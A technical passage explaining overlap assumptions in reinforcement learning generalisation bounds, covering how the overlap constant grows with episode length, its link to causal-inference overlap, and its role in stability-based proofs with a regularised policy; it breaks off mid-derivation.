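# Overlap assumptions between environments and why generalisation bounds for policies need them

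## Training a policy on sampled environments and testing it on a new one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a reward or a penalty after each action. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from what the program has observed so far. Developers often train a policy in a limited number of environments and then use it in others, and theorists have tried to prove limits on how much worse it can perform there. Some of these proofs rely on an overlap assumption, which requires any two environments to produce any given record of experience with roughly similar probabilities under the same policy.

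A robot has to find a target in a maze. Its developers use a computer program to generate N random mazes, train the robot on them in simulation for as long as they like, and then test it in one more maze from the same program. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent on a task of this kind, with randomly generated mazes that it saw only as images. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.001 for hitting a wall and 0.04 for every step. The question is how well we should expect such an agent to do in a maze it has never entered.

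### Environments, histories and the prior

Formally, each maze is an environment, modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (here, the robot's position), actions, a cost for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each next state and depend only on the current state and action. After H steps the episode ends and the robot returns to a starting state. Some authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only changes the sign.

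The setup used here comes from *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021). All environments share the same states, actions, starting distribution and episode length, so only costs and transition probabilities vary. Costs come from a finite set between 0 and a maximum C_max, a non-standard restriction that keeps the number of possible histories finite. The learner can run the N training simulators any number of times, so its data is limited only by the number of mazes. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, deriving a bound for training data in which each step depends on the one before. The N mazes don't depend on each other in this way because the generator draws them independently.

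The history at step t is the record of everything up to that point:

$$h_t = (s_0, a_0, c_0, \;\dots,\; s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c_{t-1}, s_t).$$

A history-dependent policy π(a | h_t) assigns a probability to each action after each history. The training environments and the test environment all come from the same prior distribution P(M), which in the example is the maze generator.

The policy takes the whole history as input because the present state is enough to determine what can happen next only if the environment is known. Suppose the generator makes icy and dry mazes equally often, and that a robot driving forward slips with probability 0.6 on ice and 0.1 on a dry floor. After one slip, the probability that the maze is icy rises from 0.5 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. After two slips it is about 0.97. If the short route to the target runs along a ledge, a robot that has slipped twice should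 go round, while one that reaches the same junction without slipping should take the ledge. A policy whose only input is the current junction has to treat both robots the same way.

The updated probability is the posterior over environments, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(M \mid h_t) \propto P(h_t \mid M; \pi)\,P(M).$$

The first factor on the right is the visitation probability, the chance that policy π in environment M produces history h_t. It is a product of one-step terms:

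$$P(h_t \mid M;\pi) = P_{\text{init}}(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,P_M(s_{k+1}, c_k \mid s_k, a_k).$$

The π terms are the same in every environment, so they cancel when the posterior is scaled to sum to one. Every policy that could have produced a given history therefore leads to the same posterior, as Dimitrakakis (2013) notes in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*. The policy still determines which histories occur.

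### Population cost, empirical cost and regret

Write J_M(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over T steps in environment M. The quantity that matters at test time is the population cost, which averages J_M(π) over all the environments the generator might produce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P}\big[J_M(\pi)\big], \qquad J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1} \,\big|\, M, \pi\big].$$

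The policy that makes this as small as possible is the Bayes-optimal policy, π_BO. It explores, but only as far as exploring pays for itself within the T steps. Nobody can compute it outside very small problems, as Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD*, so its main use in the theory is as a standard of comparison. The regret of a policy is its distance from that standard:

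$$\mathcal{R}_T(\pi) = \mathcal{L}(\pi) - \mathcal{L}(\pi_{BO}).$$

This standard is modest enough that zero regret is possible, because the Bayes-optimal policy also has to search without being told which maze it is in. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines regret differently, by comparing the learner with an agent that is given the right policy from the first step. Under that definition, even the best learner unavoidably loses some reward in every new run until it has identified its environment, so regret grows in proportion to the number of runs.

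Regret is also an average over the prior. A robot that fails completely in one maze out of a thousand, and does as well as π_BO in the rest, has a small regret. A guarantee for every maze would be much stronger, and much of the case for or against overlap depends on whether one wants that or a guarantee on average.

The developers do not know the prior. They have N draws from it, and can therefore measure only the empirical cost:

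$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{M_i}(\pi).$$

The policy that minimises it is the empirical risk minimisation (ERM) policy. The two formulas have the same shape, with the N sampled environments in place of the prior, so the ERM policy is exactly the Bayes-optimal policy under the false assumption that no other environments exist. Early in an episode, such a policy may spend a few steps identifying which of the N mazes it is in, after which it can follow a memorised route.

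The policy that performs best in the training environments can be a poor choice in new ones. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which works whenever it reads the map correctly. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so minimising empirical cost selects map-reading. In new zoos, map-reading is the worse choice if the robot misreads more than 5% of maps.

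### One episode or several

The episode length H and the total number of steps T are separate quantities. If T = H, the robot has one episode in the test maze and can use what it learns about the layout only until that episode ends. If T = kH, it has k episodes, each beginning at the start of the same maze with the target in the same place, so it can use what it learned in earlier episodes. Researchers often call this k-shot learning. The history carries over from one episode to the next. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, and cleared that memory only when the maze changed.

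A gridworld example from Zintgraf and colleagues illustrates how much the extra episodes help. The agent has 15 steps per episode to reach a goal hidden in a known region. The posterior starts uniform over the region's cells, and the agent rules out each empty cell it visits. The Bayes-optimal policy searches the remaining cells systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as a policy given the goal's location from the start. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut in which the agent samples a possible goal from the posterior and walks straight to it, needs six episodes to do as well.

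The number of steps left also changes which policy is best. Duan and colleagues tested their method on small random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. With 10 episodes in each environment, it collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm they tried. With 100 episodes, it collected less than the best hand-designed algorithm, 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9. They explain the lead at 10 episodes by the 140 unknown parameters in each environment, which are far too many to estimate in that time, so it is better to stop exploring sooner than the standard algorithms do. They attribute the deficit at 100 episodes to a harder training problem. Generalisation results therefore need to specify T, because a policy that is nearly Bayes-optimal for one episode can be a poor choice for fifty.

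### What a generalisation bound guarantees

The idea of a generalisation bound comes from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Suppose developers want a classifier that names the object in a photograph. They collect N labelled photographs, drawn independently from some source, and choose the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. They know its error rate on this sample but not on new photographs from the same source. A generalisation bound limits how much higher the error rate on new photographs can be.

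In the simplest case the developers choose among K candidate classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every candidate then satisfies

$$\text{error on new photographs} \;\le\; \text{error on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With a thousand candidates, ten thousand photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points. δ allows for an unlucky sample. K appears because the developers pick the candidate that looks best, and a candidate can look best by luck, so the margin has to hold for all K candidates at once. Results of this form are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

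For policies, mazes take the place of photographs and total cost takes the place of error. The comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy then splits into three parts. Writing π̂ for the ERM policy,

$$\mathcal{R}_T(\hat\pi) = \big[\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi)-\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\hat\pi)-\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_{BO})\big] + \big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_{BO})-\mathcal{L}(\pi_{BO})\big].$$

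The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the lowest empirical cost of all policies. The last bracket concerns a policy that does not depend on the sample, so its average cost over N independent mazes approaches its expected cost as N grows. Bounding regret therefore mostly means bounding the first bracket, which is the gap between the trained policy's expected cost on new mazes and its average cost on the training mazes.

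Experimenters measure the same gap directly. In Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, the usual protocol trains a policy for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then tests it on the full distribution of levels. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn against treating a small gap as success, since a policy that acts at random will probably have no gap. Regret avoids this problem because it compares the policy with the best achievable one.

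### Inputs that depend on the policy

The generator draws mazes independently, just as the photographer's source supplies photographs. A classifier receives a single photograph, and its answer doesn't affect which one it receives. A policy in a maze, however, receives a new input at every step, and each input after the first depends on the policy's earlier actions and on how that maze responded to them. The formula for the visitation probability includes both the policy's actions, through π, and the maze's responses, through P_M. Changing either factor changes the histories the policy will encounter.

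A test maze can produce inputs that no training maze could, even though the same generator produced them all. For example, the test maze may have an opening where all N training mazes had a wall. Once the robot goes through the opening, its history has probability zero in every training maze. The empirical cost is a sum over histories that occur in the training mazes, so minimising it does not determine what the policy does after any other history.

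Ghosh and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment designed to be as close to supervised learning as possible. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and sees the same picture again, until it guesses right or the episode runs out. They trained a policy with DQN, a standard algorithm, and compared it with two variants, one that guesses at random after a first miss and one that works down its list of likely labels. All three did equally well on the training pictures. On new pictures the DQN policy did worst, because whenever its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ran out. An agent that has learned its training pictures labels them correctly on the first try, so its training score doesn't measure how it behaves after a mistake.

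### When the agent can see which environment it is in

In many benchmarks and applications, a parameter called the context determines the costs and transitions and stays fixed throughout an episode. Hallak and colleagues introduced the term contextual MDP for this setting. Their example was a website, where a visitor's age, location and device affect his behaviour, do not change during the visit, and may be unknown to the site. Most of their paper assumes the context is hidden, but here the term refers to what they call the simplest case, in which the agent observes the context.

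Tamar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their setting by adding a constant environment identifier to the state. The posterior then collapses onto one environment at the first step, so the robot no longer has to work out which maze it is in.

Seeing the identifier also makes generalisation harder because two environments with different identifiers share no history, since even their first states differ. Hallak and colleagues had noticed that putting a static feature into the state splits the process into separate chains with no transitions between them. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a definition in which the training and test contexts come from one distribution but form disjoint sets. If the agent observes the context, every input it receives at test time is therefore new. It can succeed only if it treats a new identifier like some of the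 old ones, and the definition of a contextual MDP does not guarantee that this is correct.

Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove performance guarantees from the contextual structure alone, though they don't prove this. Some further assumption has to specify what the environments have in common that makes success in one evidence about another. One candidate is that they are all drawn from the same prior, but other assumptions are possible.

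## What the overlap assumption says and how large its constant gets

Two mazes from the same generator can still give a robot entirely different experiences. Tamar and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, exclude this with a condition they call Assumption 1. Take any two environments that the prior can produce, and run the same policy in both. Every history must then have roughly the same probability in one as in the other. "Roughly" means within a fixed factor D, the overlap constant:

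$$P(h_t \mid M;\pi) \;\le\; D\,P(h_t \mid M';\pi)\qquad\text{for all } M,\ M',\ \pi \text{ and } h_t.$$

The assumption also holds with M and M' swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between 1/D and D. D is at least 1, because the probabilities of all histories of a given length sum to one in each environment. It equals 1 only if all the environments behave identically. It is infinite if some history can occur in one environment but not in another, as in ordinary mazes, where a robot that drives north from a given cell reaches the next cell in one maze and hits a wall in another.

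Tamar and colleagues summarise the assumption by saying that two environments "cannot visit completely different histories given the same policy". The formula is stricter. With D = 10, it also excludes two environments that can produce exactly the same histories if any one history is eleven times as likely in one environment as in the other.

### The matrix form

The paper writes the assumption with matrices, because its proof compares weighted sums over all histories. Let **P**_M^π be a square matrix with one row and one column for every possible history. Each entry is the probability that one more step in environment M, under policy π, turns the row's history into the column's history. Let μ be the vector of starting probabilities. Write G_M for the inverse of the matrix I − **P**_M^π, where I is the identity matrix. The assumption is then that some finite D satisfies

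$$\mu^{\top}G_M\,x \;\le\; D\,\mu^{\top}G_{M'}\,x$$

for any two environments, any policy and any vector x with one entry per history.

The inverse equals I + **P** + **P**² + … + **P**^T. The sum stops at **P**^T because no history is longer than T steps. Multiplying μ by the k-th power gives the probabilities of all histories of k steps, so multiplying μ by the whole sum gives the visitation probability of every history. The left side of the inequality is therefore the sum of P(h | M; π)·x(h) over all histories h, and the right side is D times the same sum for M'. If x is 1 for a single history and 0 for the rest, the inequality reduces to the ratio form above. Conversely, summing the ratio form over all histories with non-negative weights x(h) gives the matrix form.

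That equivalence needs the entries of x to be non-negative. The paper allows any real vector, which can't be meant literally. If the inequality held for both x and −x, the two sides would be equal for every x. Since the starting probabilities sum to one in every environment, D would then be 1 and all environments would be identical. The slip doesn't affect the results, because the entries of x in the proofs are distances between two policies' action probabilities, which are never negative.

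### Why D can grow exponentially with the horizon

Both sides of the comparison have the same starting distribution and the same policy, so these factors of the visitation probability cancel and only the transition terms remain:

$$\frac{P(h_t \mid M;\pi)}{P(h_t \mid M';\pi)} = \prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{P_M(s_{k+1},c_k \mid s_k,a_k)}{P_{M'}(s_{k+1},c_k \mid s_k,a_k)}.$$

D therefore depends only on the environments. If the inequality holds for one policy that picks every action with positive probability, it holds for every policy. This is because such a policy can produce every possible history, and the ratio for a given history is the same under any policy that can produce it.

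Let q be the largest ratio between any two environments' probabilities for the same single transition and cost, counting 0/0 as 1. Each factor in the product is at most q, so the ratio for a whole history is at most q^T, and D can be of that order.

| One-step ratio q | q^T for T = 10 | q^T for T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 6 | about 60 million | about 10^78 |

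Even environments that differ by at most 1% in every transition probability can reach a ratio of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps.

q^T is a ceiling, and D reaches it only if one history can contain the most revealing transition at every step. This happens easily. In the icy and dry mazes described earlier, the slip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 give a one-step ratio of 6. A robot that drives forward ten times and slips every time has produced a history about 60 million times likelier on ice. That history is rare even there, with a probability of 0.6%, but Assumption 1 makes no exception for rare histories.

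The same exponential growth appears when the environment stays fixed and the policy changes. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) train a program that decides which language-model agents to call on a task, and use records from the old version to estimate how well an updated version would do. The transition probabilities cancel, leaving the action probabilities. Their overlap assumption is that the new version makes no action more than W times as likely as the old one did, so the ratio for a record of t steps can reach W^t. They can keep W close to 1 by making each update small. Developers who train on sampled environments can't control D this way unless they can change the environments.

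### Adding noise to every transition

One such change is to add noise. Suppose that at every step, with probability α, the environment ignores its usual rules and picks the next state and the cost uniformly at random. Every transition then has a probability of at least α/(|S||C|), where |S| is the number of states and |C| the number of possible costs. No history that is possible in one environment is impossible in another, and D is finite. Tamar and colleagues put the one-step ratio at

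$$q \le \frac{(1-\alpha)\,|S||C|}{\alpha}.$$

(The exact maximum is larger by 1, which makes no practical difference.)

With 1% noise, 100 states and 10 cost levels, q is about 99,000. After ten steps, q^T is about 10^50. D is finite, but far too large for a bound that grows with it to be useful in practice.

Adding more noise doesn't help much. If half of all steps are random, q falls to about 1,000 and the ten-step figure to about 10^30, but a robot that lands in a random cell on half its steps can hardly carry out a task. q is also larger in larger environments, because the same noise is spread over more states. With a million states instead of 100, 1% noise gives a q of nearly a billion.

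The noise also has to be present in the test environment, because Assumption 1 covers every environment the prior can produce. If only the training simulators have random jumps, D is still infinite whenever a noiseless test maze has an opening in a new place or a wall where the simulators have an opening.

### Environments that differ in only a few places

D can be much smaller if the environments share most of their transitions. Suppose they differ only in a set of states that a policy can visit at most k times per episode. Every step from any other state contributes a factor of 1 to the ratio. With T/H episodes, at most kT/H factors differ from 1, so D is of order q^(kT/H).

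For example, a robot has four episodes of 50 steps, and the mazes differ only in how often a certain door sticks, with q = 2. If the robot can try the door only once per episode, D is at most 2⁴ = 16. The general ceiling, q^T, is 2^200, or about 10^60.

The limit on visits has to hold for every policy. If the robot can back away and try again, it may be able to try the door 25 times per episode, which raises the ceiling to 2^100 even if no sensible policy would do this. The door can be more likely to stick in one maze than in another, but if it is always locked in one and always open in another, q is infinite, and a single visit makes D infinite too.

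### Shared support, bounded ratios and average ratios

Several different conditions go by the name of overlap. The weakest is shared support, which requires only that every history possible in one environment is possible in the other, however unlikely it is there. Assumption 1 requires a bounded ratio, meaning that one finite D covers every history and every pair of environments. Between these lie conditions that limit the ratio only on average over the histories that M produces. Two common measures of this kind are the chi-square divergence and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

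$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim M}\!\left[\frac{P(h\mid M)}{P(h\mid M')}\right]-1,\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim M}\!\left[\ln\frac{P(h\mid M)}{P(h\mid M')}\right].$$

These measures can differ widely. For ten forward drives on ice compared with ten on a dry floor, the largest ratio is about 60 million and the expected ratio is about 590,000. The KL divergence is 7.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1,800. This is also the ratio for a run with six slips in ten, the average number on ice. The ratios all grow exponentially with the number of drives, while the KL divergence, being a logarithm, grows in proportion to it. Even so, a guarantee based on the typical ratio depends on a much smaller number than one based on the largest.

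With finitely many histories and environments, shared support implies a finite D, because D is the largest of finitely many finite ratios. With infinitely many environments, this no longer follows. Suppose each maze has its own slip probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Any two mazes can then produce the same histories, but no single D covers all pairs, because one maze's slip probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Yet the KL divergence between two randomly drawn mazes averages only 0.5 per forward drive. An average-case guarantee may therefore be possible despite the extreme pairs, which a guarantee for every environment has to cover.

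Continuous measurements cause a similar problem. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that if a quantity is normally distributed in two groups, the ratio grows without limit at extreme values unless the two distributions are identical. If a sensor's readings are normally distributed, with a mean one standard deviation higher in one environment than in another, D is infinite, while the KL divergence for one reading is 0.5 and the chi-square divergence is about 1.7.

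*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. Its standard results assume a bounded ratio between the probabilities with which the two policies visit a state. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) replaces this with a weaker overlap assumption, that very large ratios are rare. Estimates are still possible, but in one class of problems that the paper studies, no method can make the error shrink as fast as 1/√T, the usual rate for T steps of data.

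### Overlap of histories and overlap of states

Assumption 1 concerns whole histories. A milder condition would require only that a policy's probability of being in a given state at a given step be similar across environments. Overlap of histories implies this condition, because the probability of being in a state at a given step is the sum of the probabilities of all histories that end there at that step. If each of those histories is at most D times as likely in one environment as in another, then so is the state.

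The converse is false. Suppose a robot starts in the left or right half of a room with probability 1/2 each. At each step, it stays where it is with probability 0.9 in environment A and changes sides with probability 0.9 in environment B. In both environments, it is on the left with probability 1/2 at every step, so the ratio for states is 1. But a history in which it stays put ten times in a row is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times more likely in A. The ratio for states is still 1 because the probability of a state is a sum over all the histories that end there, some more likely in A and others more likely in B.

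Overlap of states is often enough when the policy can see everything that matters in the current state. According to the 2024 study of weak overlap, the error in off-policy evaluation can grow exponentially with the number of steps in general, but not if the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robot that doesn't know which maze it is in instead faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. Treating each history as a state turns a POMDP back into an ordinary MDP. However, *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) explains that the ratios between state probabilities then become ratios between history probabilities, which can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

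Zhang and Jiang found conditions on the hidden states that avoid this growth for policies without memory. Their follow-up, *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025), proves that such conditions are not enough for policies that use the history, at least for methods that don't model the environment. They left open whether methods that do model it could succeed when the policy that collected the data also used the history.

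Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, gives a small example in which they can't. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane or pass through one of two gates, each of which puts it in a particular lane. The two candidate environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other. The task is to estimate the expected reward of a policy that always continues, using episodes recorded by a policy that sometimes takes a gate.

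From the second step on, the recording policy is in each lane with probability at least 1/3, so the records cover both hidden states well. But once the policy has passed through a gate, its lane no longer depends on the unknown first transition, and the rest of the episode contains no information about which environment it is in. Only episodes in which the policy never passes through a gate are useful. They make up (1/3)(2/3)^(H−2) of all episodes of H steps, or about one in 22,000 at H = 24. Estimating the value correctly with 90% probability requires 43 episodes at H = 4 and 143,982 at H = 24. If the policy that always continues could collect its own data, seven episodes would be enough at any length.

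Jajoo compares two policies in one environment, whereas Assumption 1 compares two environments under one policy. In both cases the exponential factor comes from the probability of a whole history, and good coverage of individual states doesn't remove it.

### What overlap implies about identifying the environment

The ratio that D limits is also the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Dividing the posterior probability of one environment by that of another gives

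$$\frac{P(M\mid h_t)}{P(M'\mid h_t)} = \frac{P(h_t\mid M;\pi)}{P(h_t\mid M';\pi)}\cdot\frac{P(M)}{P(M')} \;\le\; D\,\frac{P(M)}{P(M')}.$$

No history can shift the odds between two environments by more than a factor of D. If the prior contains two equally likely environments and D = 3, the odds never exceed 3 to 1, so the agent can never be more than 75% sure which one it is in, however long it explores. With a hundred equally likely environments and the same D, no history can raise the probability of any one of them from 1% to more than about 2.9%.

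Costs are part of the history and never negative, so D also limits how differently a policy can perform across environments. If D = 3, a policy with an expected total cost of 10 in one environment can't have one above 30 in any other.

The assumption is therefore mildest, and a bound that grows with D is tightest, when the environments are hard to tell apart. But a policy gains little by adapting to such environments. The robot avoids the ledge after slipping twice because the slips change the odds of ice by a factor of 36, so even this modest inference requires a D of at least 36.

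Other regret bounds need the opposite condition. *OMGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated business problems such as setting prices when demand is unknown. Regret here is the shortfall against a decision-maker who knows the environment, so the model has to find out which environment it is in. The paper assumes that each step provides at least a minimum amount of information, measured by the KL divergence, for telling the true environment from any other. One part of the bound shrinks as this minimum grows. Over a long run the information adds up without limit, while a fixed D caps the total, so the two assumptions can't both hold for long episodes with the same D.

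### Overlap in causal inference

The term "overlap" comes from causal inference, where statisticians estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, for example, they compare patients who took it with patients who did not but who have similar covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as age and diagnosis. This works only if patients of every kind appear in both groups. If every patient over 80 took the drug, the records contain no untreated patients of that age to compare them with.

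The propensity score e(X) is the probability that a patient with covariates X receives the treatment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines overlap as 0 < e(X) < 1 and adds that many analyses need a stricter version, η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. They need it because the variance of the standard estimators contains the terms 1/e(X) and 1/(1 − e(X)), which grow without limit as the score approaches 0 or 1.

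D'Amour and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that strict overlap is equivalent to a bounded ratio between the covariate distributions of the two groups. If the groups are equally large, the largest ratio is (1 − η)/η, which corresponds to D and equals 3 when η = 1/4. They also prove that, under strict overlap, no method can use the covariates to guess who was treated with accuracy above 1 − η, which is 75% for the same η. The same limit applies to an agent guessing which of two equally likely environments it is in.

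Strict overlap is much more restrictive than it looks when the data have many covariates. The constant η limits the total difference between the groups, however many covariates there are, so the average difference per covariate has to shrink as their number grows. For example, if the groups are equally large, η = 0.1, and the covariates are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, then the group means can differ by an average of at most 0.27 standard deviations per covariate with 100 covariates, and at most 0.027 with 10,000. Larger average differences are possible only if the covariates are strongly correlated.

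The steps of an episode correspond to the covariates in D'Amour and colleagues' analysis. η = 0.1 corresponds to D = 9, and their formula then limits the KL divergence for an entire history to about 1.76, whatever its length. One forward drive on ice contributes 0.75, so three drives exceed the limit. For D to stay fixed as episodes get longer, the average step has to provide less and less information about the environment.

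Recording more covariates makes it more plausible that statisticians have accounted for every relevant difference between the groups, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible. Similarly, a better camera gives a robot a more detailed history, which lets it adapt better, but D can only stay the same or grow because the environments may differ in any of the added details.

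D'Amour and colleagues point out that strict overlap can remain plausible with many covariates if treatment depends on them only through a short summary. Overlap in the summary then guarantees overlap in the full data. The mazes that differ only in a sticking door have this structure, because the record of what happened at the door contains all the information about which maze the robot is in. D therefore depends on the number of attempts at the door, not on the length of the episode.

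## How overlap enters the proof of a generalisation bound

Tamar and colleagues use overlap to prove that a trained policy changes little when one maze is removed from the training set. This property is a form of uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in *Stability and Generalization* (2002) as a tool for proving generalisation bounds. Unlike the earlier bound for K classifiers, which has to hold for every candidate at once, a stability bound depends only on how the learner's choice changes when the data change.

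### Uniform stability

Take any training set, remove any one example, and train again. The learner is uniformly stable with parameter β if the loss on every possible example changes by at most β. For policies, the examples are environments and the loss is the expected total cost. If π̂ is the policy trained on all N mazes and π̂₋ⱼ is the policy trained without maze j, the condition is

$$\big|J_M(\hat\pi_{-j}) - J_M(\hat\pi)\big| \le \beta \qquad\text{for every environment } M,\text{ every } j \text{ and every training set.}$$

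This yields a generalisation bound because the training and test mazes come from the same generator and differ only in that the learner has seen the training mazes. If seeing a maze can change the policy's loss in it by only a small amount, the average training loss can't be much lower than the average test loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff swap one training example for a fresh one to show that the expected gap is at most 2β.

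The developers have only one training set, which may be an unlucky one, so they also need to know how far the gap can stray from its expected value. Replacing one of the N mazes changes the population cost by at most 2β. It changes the empirical cost by at most 2β + b/N, where b is the largest possible loss. The gap therefore moves by at most 4β + b/N. A standard result called McDiarmid's inequality says that a quantity which depends on N independent inputs, and only weakly on each, rarely strays from its mean by much more than √N times the effect of one input. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

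$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\hat\pi) + 2\beta + (4N\beta + b)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

β has to shrink in proportion to 1/N for this to be useful, because the formula multiplies it by N. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If β = 1/N, the gap is at most about 0.06. If β = 1/√N, or 0.01, the formula gives about 4.9, which says nothing about a loss that can't exceed 1.

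### Why the policy needs a regulariser

The ERM policy is not uniformly stable. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right at its first step, and a wrong turn costs 1. The target is on the left in 51 of 101 training mazes and on the right in the other 50. The robot cannot see any difference between the two kinds of maze, so the ERM policy always turns left. Replacing one of the 51 mazes with one whose target is on the right makes the ERM policy always turn right, which changes the cost by 1 in every maze.

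Bousquet and Elisseeff found the same problem in classification. If a classifier's answers are scored only as right or wrong, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the learner ignores its data. They concluded that their method suits learners that minimise both the training error and a regulariser (a penalty that discourages extreme solutions), but not learners that minimise the training error alone.

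Tamar and colleagues penalise policies that are far from uniform, meaning far from giving every action the same probability. The regularised cost is

$$J^{\lambda}_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t + \lambda\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\|^2 \,\Big|\, M,\pi\Big], \qquad \|\pi(\cdot\mid h)\|^2=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)^2.$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared action probabilities, multiplied by a weight λ. With four actions, the sum is 1/4 if the policy chooses uniformly and 1 if it always takes the same action. Over T steps, the total penalty is at most λT.

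With λ = 0.1, the best policy for the 101 mazes turns left with probability 52.5% before the swap and 47.5% after it, so the cost in any maze changes by 0.05 instead of 1. With 1,001 mazes, divided 501 to 500, the same swap changes the cost by 0.005. Ten times as many mazes reduce the effect of one maze by a factor of ten, which is the 1/N rate that the stability theorem needs.

### Quadratic growth in place of convexity

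This example has a single decision, so the expected cost is linear in the probability of turning left. Over several steps the expected cost is no longer linear, and the usual proof that regularised learners are stable fails.

The usual proof relies on convexity. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume that the loss is convex in the learner's output, and show that support vector machines, ridge regression and similar methods have a β proportional to 1/(λN).

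The expected cost of a policy isn't convex in its action probabilities, because it involves products of those probabilities at successive steps. Suppose a robot reaches its target if it turns the same way at two junctions in a row, and the cost is 0 if it reaches the target and 1 if it doesn't. "Always left" and "always right" both have cost 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at each junction. This policy fails half the time, so its expected cost is 0.5, whereas convexity would require 0.

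Tamar and colleagues replace convexity with quadratic growth, which requires only that the cost rise at least as fast as the squared distance from the best policy. The cost can curve in any direction between two policies that are both far from the best one.

A regularised MDP has this property because of what happens after each single history. Suppose the agent is about to choose an action and will follow the best policy from then on. Its expected remaining cost is linear in the probabilities it gives to the actions now, and the penalty adds λ times the sum of their squares. The result is a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is the best policy's choice. Moving the action probabilities away from that point by a distance Δ(h) raises the cost by at least (λ/2)Δ(h)². (The squared penalty as written here gives λΔ(h)², but the smaller constant is enough.) The extra cost of a whole policy π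 is the sum of these increases over all histories, each weighted by the probability that π produces it:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\lambda}(\pi) - \hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\lambda}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h \bar w(h)\,\Delta(h)^2, \qquad \Delta(h)=\|\pi(\cdot\mid h)-\hat\pi(\cdot\mid h)\|.$$

Here π̂ is the policy with the lowest regularised training cost, and w̄(h) is the probability of history h under the training mixture, meaning the probability that h occurs when we pick one of the N mazes at random and run π in it. If π never produces a history in any training maze, that history has weight zero, so differences between π and π̂ there do not count, however large they are.

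The inequality builds on earlier work on training speed. In *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2019) studied an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They proved that its error after N rounds is of order 1/√N in an ordinary MDP and 1/N in a regularised one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Convex optimisation has similar rates, although neither kind of MDP is convex.

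### Removing one environment

Let π̂ be the regularised policy trained on all N mazes, and π̂₋ⱼ the one trained without maze j. Let w_M(h) be the probability that π̂₋ⱼ produces history h in maze M, w_j(h) the same probability in maze j, and w̄(h) its average over the N training mazes. Δ(h) is now the distance between the action probabilities of π̂₋ⱼ and π̂ after h.

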